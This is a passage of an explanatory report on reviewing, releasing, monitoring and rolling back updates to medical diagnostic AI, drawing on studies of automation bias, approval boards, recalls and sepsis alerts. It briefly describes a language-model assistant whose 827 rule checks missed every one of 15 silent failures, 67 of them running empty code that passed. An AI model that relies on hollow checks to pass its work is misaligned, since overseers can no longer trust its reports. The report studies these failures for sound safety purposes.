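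A later version, 0.18.0, passed even though its sensitivity on the test set was 0.85, down from 0.92 for the previous version. The pass rule compared each version with the developer's own claims. The developer had claimed a sensitivity of 0.87 for version 0.16.0 but claimed only 0.82 for 0.18.0, which the new version exceeded. Version 0.18.0 became part of a paid service under Moscow's compulsory health insurance in January 2023.

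The programme also shows how hard it is to tell whether a reviewer has noticed a bad update. Every month, a radiologist scored a random sample of the software's results (80 examinations by 2022). The scores dipped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the dip to a new radiologist taking over the scoring in month 15. However, version 0.17.0 went into service the same month, and its specificity on the test set was eight points below its predecessor's. Most women who have a mammogram are healthy, so extra false alarms would also have lowered the scores. Nobody can separate the two explanations now, but they could have been separated if both radiologists had scored the same 80 examinations for one month.

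The testers have probably stopped other products. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, a study of CT software from the same programme, excluded products that the programme had suspended or discontinued, or that had failed its performance checks. It does not report how many it excluded, out of the 52 models that have taken part in the programme. In British Columbia, the expert audit of the cancer registry's model found serious errors, but only after the model was in use.

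### Experiments with faulty software

Several research teams have given clinicians wrong advice from software and measured how often the clinicians followed it. Following such advice when other evidence contradicts it is called automation bias.

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read short descriptions of patients whose lungs were failing, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

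Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). Half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions. These reduced the loss from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

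A developer may want to include heatmaps of this kind in release review documents to show that the candidate is using the right part of the scan. Jabbour and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers should not rely on them to reveal a fault. Other kinds of explanation may work better. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several studies, explanations that used comparable cases or recognisable medical concepts were associated with better results, including on measures of automation bias. Heatmaps and similar methods mostly improved clinicians' opinion of the software, and their effects on clinicians' decisions were less clear. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues call this evidence "methodologically fragile".

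The wording of the advice can matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Some participants also saw the output of a language model that was more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim.

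Participants without AI showed no significant bias. When the biased model made an outright recommendation, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to about 40%. Medical training did little to reduce the bias, since the ratios for non-clinicians were 1.55 and 1.72.

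Other participants saw the same biased output as a flag for "risk of violence", with no advice on what to do. In this group the racial and religious differences were not significant. That result alone is weak evidence, because the range of plausible values for race was wide enough to include the original effect. Better evidence is that a flag from the biased model had no detectable effect on whether clinicians called the police, whereas an outright recommendation nearly tripled the odds. Flags also had a drawback, because clinicians gave them less weight than recommendations even when the model was unbiased.

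Release reviewers often get advice in the form of a recommendation. AEGIS, for example, labels a candidate "approve" before anyone reviews it. A statement that sensitivity has fallen by 2.6 points since the first version would be closer to a flag. Nobody has tested whether flags and recommendations affect release reviews differently, but changing the wording would cost a company almost nothing.

#### Experience as protection

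The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that tested automation bias in reading mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Two newer studies made similar comparisons. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), 21 clinicians judged children's records for signs of autism, sometimes with software that suggested a diagnosis. The table shows how wrong advice changed the results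 at different levels of experience.

| Task and measure | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: correct ratings with right advice, then with wrong advice | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 82.3%, then 45.5% |
| Brain scans: ratings of "unremarkable" without AI, then with a false AI finding | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 60.0%, then 46.7% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |
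| Autism: correct decisions with right advice, then with wrong advice | 68.8%, then 0% | – | 56.3%, then 66.7% |

Experience helped in all three studies, but by different amounts. The most experienced mammogram readers still lost 37 points, while the scores of the most experienced readers in the aneurysm study did not change. The newer studies are small. Each aneurysm figure comes from only 30 ratings, and the autism percentages imply that clinicians made only about ten decisions with wrong advice. The mammogram study is better evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead specialists, though its suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often.

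Experienced readers have also made mistakes when using real products. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* cites research on older mammography software whose incorrect prompts lowered the sensitivity of the more discerning readers by up to 14.5 percentage points. A company should still choose a senior clinician for its release review, but even a senior clinician should diagnose the cases on which the two models disagree before seeing either model's answer.

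A release reviewer could record a loss of sensitivity and still approve the candidate because the system recommended it. Trainee radiologists did something similar in a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, in which they assessed breast images alongside AI estimates of cancer risk, some of them wrong. The trainees put some cases in the correct category despite a wrong estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate.

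### Judging a patient's scan and judging a test report

These experiments apply best to the part of a release review where clinicians read individual scans. A reviewer who sees the updated model's answer beside a scan is in nearly the same position as the radiologists in the mammogram study. The experiments apply less directly to most of the review, which consists of reading a report about thousands of patients.

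A test report can show changes in performance that no clinician would notice at work. Suppose a radiologist reads 400 head scans a month, four of which show a bleed, and an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. The software would miss one more bleed about every five months, which she could easily attribute to chance. The release reviewers can see the same drop in one row of a table, provided the developer tested enough patients.

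A radiologist can look at the scan and form her own opinion, but the release reviewers have a summary that the developer prepared. If the developer left out a group of patients or used unreliable diagnoses, the summary may not show this. To check the figures independently, the reviewers would have to obtain the data and repeat the analysis.

Release reviewers also get less practice than radiologists. A radiologist reads thousands of scans a year and finds out what happened to some of the patients, whereas a release reviewer might see a dozen updates and will seldom learn whether a rejected one would have done harm. The most experienced aneurysm readers owed their protection to long practice at a specific task, and few people can have had comparable practice at reviewing updates.

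Automation bias could be weaker in a release review, because the reviewers have days to think and can question one another. It could also be stronger. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust, and a developer whose last six updates were all good has built trust in the same way. The reviewers may also work alongside people who have spent months on the candidate update and want it released. No experiment has measured any of these effects in a release review, so the percentages in the table cannot be used to estimate how many bad updates reviewers would approve.

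### Approval boards in ordinary software companies

Research on ordinary software is closer to release review in one respect, because it is about people who approve changes. Many companies have a change advisory board, a group that meets to approve updates before they go live. DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, has compared companies' approval processes with their change fail rates, the share of changes that cause a failure once in use.

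The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by three researchers connected with the DORA programme, reported that approval by an outside board or manager did not correlate with the change fail rate. Companies that used such approval released updates more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the researchers' verdict that it is "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, the programme's 2019 report also found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, likewise reports no link between sending every change to a board and the failure rate.

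DORA offers two explanations. Board members who are far from the work may not understand what a change will do. Slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail. Both could apply to diagnostic software. A developer that waits three months for a meeting might combine retraining, a new threshold and support for another scanner in one candidate update, and reviewers would then struggle to tell which change caused a loss of performance.

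These correlations could hide a real benefit, though. DORA lists adding more approval steps after a run of failures as a common mistake. If companies set up boards because their software is unreliable, the boards could prevent some failures and those companies would still look no better than the rest.

DORA recommends that, for each change, a colleague of the person who wrote it review and approve it, with automated tests to catch errors early and monitoring to catch the rest. For diagnostic software, this supports choosing reviewers who understand the model but did not build it.

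The advice to rely on quick detection applies less well to diagnostic AI. When an update breaks a shopping website, customers complain within minutes and the company can undo the change, but a missed breast cancer may not be discovered for two years. The longer a failure stays hidden, the more effort it is worth spending to look for it before release.

#### What a high approval rate means

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used financial firms' own records to analyse more than a million technology changes they made in 2019. The firms' review boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), and the regulator suggested that the boards might be acting more like flight controllers than as a check on quality. Some firms' boards had not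 rejected a single change, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021).

A high approval rate is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. Out-Law News reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, so most of the major changes deserved approval. To judge the boards, we would need to know whether the changes they rejected were worse than the ones they approved, and we can't know that because the rejected changes never went live.

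Developers of diagnostic software could test whether their own reviews catch harmful updates by running rejected models on the next year's confirmed cases, without showing the results to any doctor. If the rejected models turn out to be no worse than the approved ones, the reviewers are doing little more than delaying releases.

The FCA's findings are otherwise more favourable to oversight than DORA's. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. But governance covers much more than a board, and well-run firms may have set theirs up earlier, so this does not prove that approval prevents failures either.

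### Automated checks that foresaw none of 15 incidents

Automated checks, which a company might prefer if human reviewers are unreliable, can also miss failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wei Wu (2026) examined such checks in a non-medical system, a personal assistant that uses language models to run about 40 scheduled jobs. Despite 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on whether it was following its own rules, the system had 22 failures over eight weeks that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

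Wu reviewed the first 15 failures to see whether the rule checks existing at the time could have prevented them. The checks could not have prevented any, although they could have given a partial warning in two cases. Twelve of the failures were of a type that nobody had thought to check for. The checks that the operators added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. A person reading the system's output noticed about 70% of the silent failures, often because something was missing or looked odd.

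The automated checks caught none of the incidents partly because of how Wu chose the cases. Wu counted an incident only if the automated indicators had shown nothing wrong, which excluded problems that the checks had prevented. The study also covers only one system, and Wu, who owns it, classified the failures with an AI assistant. The more useful finding is that the checks missed these failures because developers can write tests only for faults that somebody has imagined. The same limit applies to the acceptance criteria in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

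People found the failures Wu reports by reading output from a system in use, after the failures had begun, so the result also does not show that human approval before release would have worked. It supports having reviewers read the candidate's reports on real scans, as the Moscow radiologist did, but offers little support for a review in which people only read a summary and sign it.

In the study, 67 of the 827 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The operators discovered this when they deliberately broke a rule to test a new check, and the check did not flag the violation. Any company with a long list of checks could have the same problem.

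### Reported injuries after AI was added to a surgical device

Evidence that an update has injured patients is scarce and disputed. The best-known case involves the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi is a surgical device, not diagnostic software, and the change added machine learning to a product already on sale. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) republishes a Reuters investigation of the case.

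TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker announced the AI features in 2021. In that time, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly gave the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

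None of this establishes that the AI caused the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, several can describe the same incident, and the FDA says they cannot be used alone to assign blame. The article also does not give the number of operations before and after the change, so the increase could partly reflect wider use of the device.

The two stroke patients are suing. One lawsuit alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the change. The other alleges that the company, Acclarent, lowered its safety standards and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the device or its AI and any injury.

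The allegation most relevant to release review is that a surgeon who advised the company had warned it of unresolved problems before the release. Reuters could not establish whether he did. If he did, the company went ahead despite the warning, so the failure would have been in acting on the problems rather than finding them. A company can guard against that by giving its clinical reviewer the power to stop a release.

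Recall figures are firmer evidence. Researchers from three American universities linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But the figures Reuters reported do not separate faults in the original product from faults that an update introduced. The tuberculosis programmes that found changed scores after software updates provide better evidence of how an update can go wrong, but the studies measured test results, not injuries.

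### The case for human approval

The strongest reason to involve people is that they can question the test itself. A candidate can meet its statistical margin even if the test cases came from the wrong hospitals, or if sensitivity was a poor measure for a disease in which false alarms lead to surgery. None of the rules in AEGIS caught the sepsis model's use of total length of stay, which a clinician could have questioned without statistics.

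Reviewers can also ask whether a proposed update suits a particular hospital. Five radiology societies warned hospitals in a 2024 statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, not to assume that a new version's intended benefits will carry over to their own practice.

The other common argument for human review is that it makes someone responsible for each update. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends responsible approval and an audit trail for each update. This is advice, not a research finding, but a named approver gives hospitals and investigators somebody to question after a bad release. Knowing that may make the approver more careful, but it does not make a hidden fault easier to see, and a company could use the signature to blame one employee for an error that the documents concealed.

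### The case against it

Human approval can also do harm by delaying good updates and weakening other checks. Developers may test less thoroughly if they expect reviewers to catch mistakes, while reviewers may assume that testing has already caught them. People can be too suspicious of software as well as too trusting. Leroy and colleagues mention earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which people preferred human decisions even when an algorithm's were better.

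Nobody has measured the numbers needed to tell whether the benefit of human review outweighs its harm. Suppose 200 candidate updates pass their statistical tests, and ten of them would harm patients. If reviewers stop half of the harmful updates and wrongly return 5% of the other 190, they stop five harmful updates and return about ten harmless ones.

| | Reviewers approve | Reviewers stop or return |
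|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful candidates | 5 | 5 |
| 190 sound candidates | about 180 | about 10 |

The reviewers would then delay two good updates for every bad one they stopped. Review would be worthwhile if a harmful release did more than twice as much damage as a delay. It often would, because a returned candidate might be ready again in a few weeks, while a harmful version could stay in use for months before anyone noticed. If the reviewers caught only one harmful candidate in ten, they would delay about ten good updates for each bad one they stopped, and the case for review would be much weaker.

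A company can estimate its own figures using the method that exposed the empty checks in Wu's system. Occasionally, someone outside the review team would submit a candidate model with a planted fault, such as training labels from a single sputum test or a test set with no images from one scanner. The quality officer would need to know about the test so that the faulty model could not reach the server. At two tests a year, a company would need a decade to collect 20 results, so companies would learn much faster if they pooled theirs.

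## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing an update

A cloud service can replace the current model with an approved candidate at every hospital on the same day, so any fault the reviewers missed can reach every hospital too. Developers can limit the damage by running the candidate silently first, releasing it to a few hospitals before the rest, and keeping the old version ready. The delays in the table are approximate because they depend on the disease and the number of patients.

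| Precaution | Mistakes of the release review it can still catch | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow testing | Shifted scores, unfamiliar scanners, incomplete images | Days, but months for a loss of sensitivity |
| Release to a few hospitals first | Slow results, confusing displays, doctors who ignore the software or trust it too much | Weeks |
| Notice to users | Conflicts the maker did not know about, such as another product that uses the scores | None, if hospitals can reply before the release |
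| Local threshold check | A threshold that does not suit the hospital's patients | Days for too many alerts, longer for missed disease |
| Visible version number | None alone, but it lets people connect a problem with an update | As soon as someone compares versions |
| Rollback | None, but it limits the harm once someone finds a mistake | Little, if the old version is still safe |

### Shadow testing

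In shadow testing, the updated model analyses live cases, but clinicians see only the current model's answers. This would reveal a shift in the score scale within days. For example, if a clinic in KwaZulu-Natal had run versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on its next 100 patients, with the threshold left at 40, it would have found about 46 referrals under version 6 and ten under version 7. Shadow testing also uses scans from the hospitals' own machines, including any machines that the reference test set left out.

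Two British examples involved new products, but the method is the same for an update. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a model on 1,052 admissions over six months and hid its predictions from clinicians. The model predicted length of stay, which a hospital knows as soon as the child goes home. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in the National Health Service. The trial's findings helped staff choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents.

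Such a test has no agreed length or design. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in use, reports that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance. Codlin and colleagues think TB programmes are unlikely to run two versions side by side. The developer of a cloud service could run both for them, because the scans already reach its server.

Silent running is also useful after a release. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four health systems that had switched to it. The original model kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

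### The first few hospitals

A silent test can't show how clinicians will react to the candidate, so the developer has to let some of them use it. Software engineers call this a canary release. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes it as sending a small share of the work to the new version and comparing quality, speed and cost.

In 2025, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, tested a tool that comments on clinicians' decisions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to receive the tool's alerts and ran it silently for the others. Watching clinicians at work revealed that many had computer systems too slow to deliver the feedback in time to be useful, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

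The first group of hospitals to receive an update should cover every common make of scanner and include some hospitals with unusual patients. If the developer asks for volunteers, it may get large hospitals with new equipment, and a fault that affects only old scanners will stay hidden until the general release.

### Version numbers, notices and thresholds

PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, requires every model to have a label before it can show results to clinicians. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) explains that the label identifies the version and gives its intended use, its performance in different patient groups, its known failures and the date of its last check. A cloud service should also store the version number with each result, so that someone investigating a missed cancer in October can tell which version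 read the scan in May.

A useful update notice would state whether the model has changed and which new threshold corresponds to the old one. It should arrive early enough for a hospital to object. Makers of TB software often left it unclear whether the model had changed.

Even a good conversion from the old scale may not suit every hospital. In the Epic study, the threshold at which version 2 recognised 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one health system and 29, 35 and 37 in the others. Version 2 had also been tuned on each system's own records, so the four models were not quite the same.

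Codlin and colleagues describe two ways for TB programmes to find a local threshold. One is to screen people without the software first and collect enough test results to choose a threshold. The other is to start with a provisional threshold and adjust it during use until the software reaches its target. A programme may have to repeat this work after each update.

### When diagnoses arrive months later

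Suppose a company's software checks chest X-rays from 100 hospitals for lung cancer. It analyses 50,000 X-rays a month, 200 of them from people with cancer, and doctors confirm each diagnosis three months after the X-ray. The current model has a sensitivity of 85%. The reviewers approve an update without realising that its true sensitivity is 80%, because their test set contained too few small tumours. The software now misses 40 cancers a month instead of 30.

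| Months since release | X-rays analysed | Extra cancers missed | Cancers with a confirmed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 150,000 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 40 | 200 |
| 5 | 250,000 | 50 | 400 |

The company needs about 342 confirmed cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It reaches that number during the fifth month. By the end of that month, the new version has read 250,000 X-rays and missed 50 cancers that the old one would have found, although radiologists may have noticed some of them.

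The number of extra misses before the company has enough evidence is:

loss of sensitivity × (cancers needed + cancers per month × months of delay)

In this example, that is 0.05 × (342 + 200 × 3), or about 47, of which 30 are due to the waiting time. If confirmation took two years, as it can for breast cancers missed at screening, the total would be about 257.

Limiting the release to ten hospitals would reduce the total to about 20, but those hospitals together see only 20 cancers a month. Collecting 342 cancers would take 17 months, plus three months for the last diagnoses to come in. Few companies would wait that long. If the company extends the release after two months because nobody has complained, it will have learned nothing about sensitivity, because no diagnoses will have come in yet.

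Counting alerts would not help either. At 90% specificity, the software flags about 5,150 X-rays a month, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 70, so a drop of ten correct alerts would go unnoticed.

The company could get an answer sooner by running the old version silently and asking radiologists to read the X-rays on which the two versions disagree. Suppose each month the old version finds 15 cancers the new one misses, and the new one finds five the old one misses. If the versions also disagree on 2% of healthy people, split evenly, radiologists would have to read about 500 X-rays flagged only by the old version. They might recognise many of the 15 cancers within the first month and could call those patients back. They would also need to read the X-rays flagged only by the new version to find out whether the update was a net loss.

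### Who can refuse or delay an update

The maker of a cloud service controls the server, so a hospital can usually keep an old version only if its contract allows it. The hospital can always stop using the product, but its doctors may depend on it. A sensible contract would let hospitals postpone routine updates for a limited time while the maker investigated their objections, but would not let them postpone a correction for a dangerous fault.

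Hospitals that can choose whether to update may stay on an old version for years. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 of the Epic sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original. Version 2 did better on every measure in all four health systems they studied. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds that found 60% of sepsis cases, version 2 raised 3 to 7 false alarms for each correct one, while the original raised 6 to 13.

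An organisation still using the original version is probably missing much of that improvement. Switching might not provide all of it, because the four health systems had tuned version 2 to their own patients. Version 2's alerts could also have affected treatment during the study, and therefore the outcomes it recorded.

Keeping old versions in use also slows monitoring of the new one. If half the hospitals in the lung cancer example refused the update, the new version would be used on only 100 cancers a month, and collecting 342 would take more than three months instead of less than two. But the hospitals that refused would provide a comparison group, and the old version would still be in working order if the company needed it.

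### When rollback fails

Restoring an old model may not restore the old results. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* points out that a model may depend on a particular way of preparing its data, so engineers may have to restore that too. They should therefore record every component of each release.

The threshold is one of those components. In Codlin and colleagues' study, Lunit's newer version needed a threshold of 0.480. With the older version, 26.4% of people with TB scored below 0.50. A programme that went back to the older version but kept the new threshold would find only about three quarters of TB cases.

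The old version may also have become unsafe because the patients or equipment have changed. Rotalinti and colleagues cite early COVID-19 models that took no account of vaccination, an omission that later affected how well they worked. A scanner upgrade, like the one in Grampian, can have the same effect on an old mammography model.

Suppose an old model has a sensitivity of 88% on old scanners but only 70% on new ones, and a faulty update has 80% on both. Going back to the old model raises overall sensitivity if fewer than 44% of diseased patients are scanned on new scanners, and lowers it above that share. The company would do better to restore the old model only at hospitals with old scanners.

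Sometimes no version is safe. Afdideh and colleagues' AEGIS system signals this by issuing a rejection and an alarm together. The hospital then has to switch the software off, and it needs enough staff to work without it.

### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had to turn off alerts from Epic's original sepsis model, although nobody had released a bad update. The hospital was using the model when COVID-19 patients began to arrive, and within three to four weeks of the first admission, nurses were reporting too many alerts.

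*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alerts to the change in patients. So many had a fever from the virus that fever no longer had the same relationship to bacterial sepsis. One of the letter's authors chaired the hospital committee that made the decision. Restoring an earlier model would not have helped, because any model from before 2020 would have been trained without data on COVID-19.

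In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later measured the increase in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients with an alert on a given day had stayed at 9–10% for nine weeks. It reached 15% two weeks after the first COVID-19 case and 21% a week later. A weekly chart of that share might have warned Michigan's committee a week or two before it acted.

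Part of the rise occurred because the hospitals cancelled routine operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. Daily alerts also rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The case is better evidence that staff can notice a large increase in alerts than that they would notice missed disease, because nurses see every false alarm but see nothing when the model fails to send an alert it should have sent. Michigan later turned the alerts back on and used the original model until it installed version 2.

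### Why adverse event reports do not show gradual decline

The FDA's main tool for tracking the safety of devices on the market is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a study of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, which conflicts with its own breakdown, where the four most reported product types account for 82%. On either figure, most AI devices have few reports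 or none.

A lack of incident reports doesn't mean that updates are safe. Each report describes one event, whereas a gradual decline is a change in how often events happen. In the lung cancer example, the software misses one cancer per hospital about every 11 weeks after the update, instead of every 14. No single missed cancer would be evidence of a malfunction, because the maker had always said that the software misses some.

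Babic and colleagues make the same point with a model that gives a patient an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but someone has to check the whole group to discover the error.

The reports are also incomplete. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, and 32% have no date, so an investigator can't tell whether those failures happened before or after an update. Both reports classified as deaths indicate that the device was not responsible. In another case, the maker of heart-scan software reported an injury after a false negative, then traced the error to one of its analysts.

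Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months on major changes to their training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They also want makers to assess performance in different groups of patients. For retrained models, this would work much better than waiting for injuries, but makers can only report changes they know about.

### Recalls of AI devices

Few authorised AI devices have been recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall for 4.8% of them, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* for 5.8%, and a third study for 6.3%.

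Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found the highest number of recalls, 182, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Reuters later cited this figure. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. When the study ended, 108 were still unresolved, including 20 open for more than three years. Devices without reported clinical validation had higher odds of a recall, which supports thorough testing before release but does not prove that poor testing caused the recalls.

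*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reviews the recorded causes of 162 recalls. Makers attributed four to a change in software design and three to poor control of software changes, together about 4%. They attributed 68 to software design in general and were still investigating 37.

Updates may cause more than 4% of recalls, because a design fault could have entered the software in a later version and the category does not record when it did. Lee, Kramer and colleagues also left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so these figures would not include a company replacing a bad cloud model without calling it a recall.

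Recalls also reveal problems slowly. Among the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Reports of problems with how people used a device were associated with roughly three times the risk of recall, although the estimate was very uncertain. A notice explaining what an update changed might prevent some of those problems.

### Monitoring by hospitals

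Hospitals have little tested advice on how to monitor AI. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 publications that described a monitoring method in enough detail to use. Only nine of them reported that anyone had tested or adopted the method in a clinic. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that researchers widely recommend monitoring but seldom settle how bad a result must be before someone acts, or who is responsible for acting.

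*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. In September 2025, the FDA invited public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

The right monitoring schedule depends on how soon the hospital learns whether the AI was right. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months without changing the models or their thresholds. Staff usually learned outcomes within hours or days in acute care, but waited weeks for them with the diagnostic and imaging systems. A hospital could check a sepsis model's sensitivity every month, but for cancer software it would at first have to rely on the share of patients flagged and on complaints from doctors.

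Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee that makes it easy for clinicians to report concerns like these and tells them what it did in response. The committee should also hear about new scanners and record systems before they arrive, since even a routine update to a record system can change the meaning of a model's inputs.

Chen and colleagues propose a smaller package for TB programmes with little money. Staff would log the software version, track the number of referrals, test a random sample of the people the software cleared, and agree in advance on what would trigger an investigation. Nobody has validated the package as a whole. Only the random tests can directly reveal missed disease, and they require many people. If 1% of those the software clears have TB, testing 300 of them would find about three cases, so clinics would have to pool their results to notice a change.
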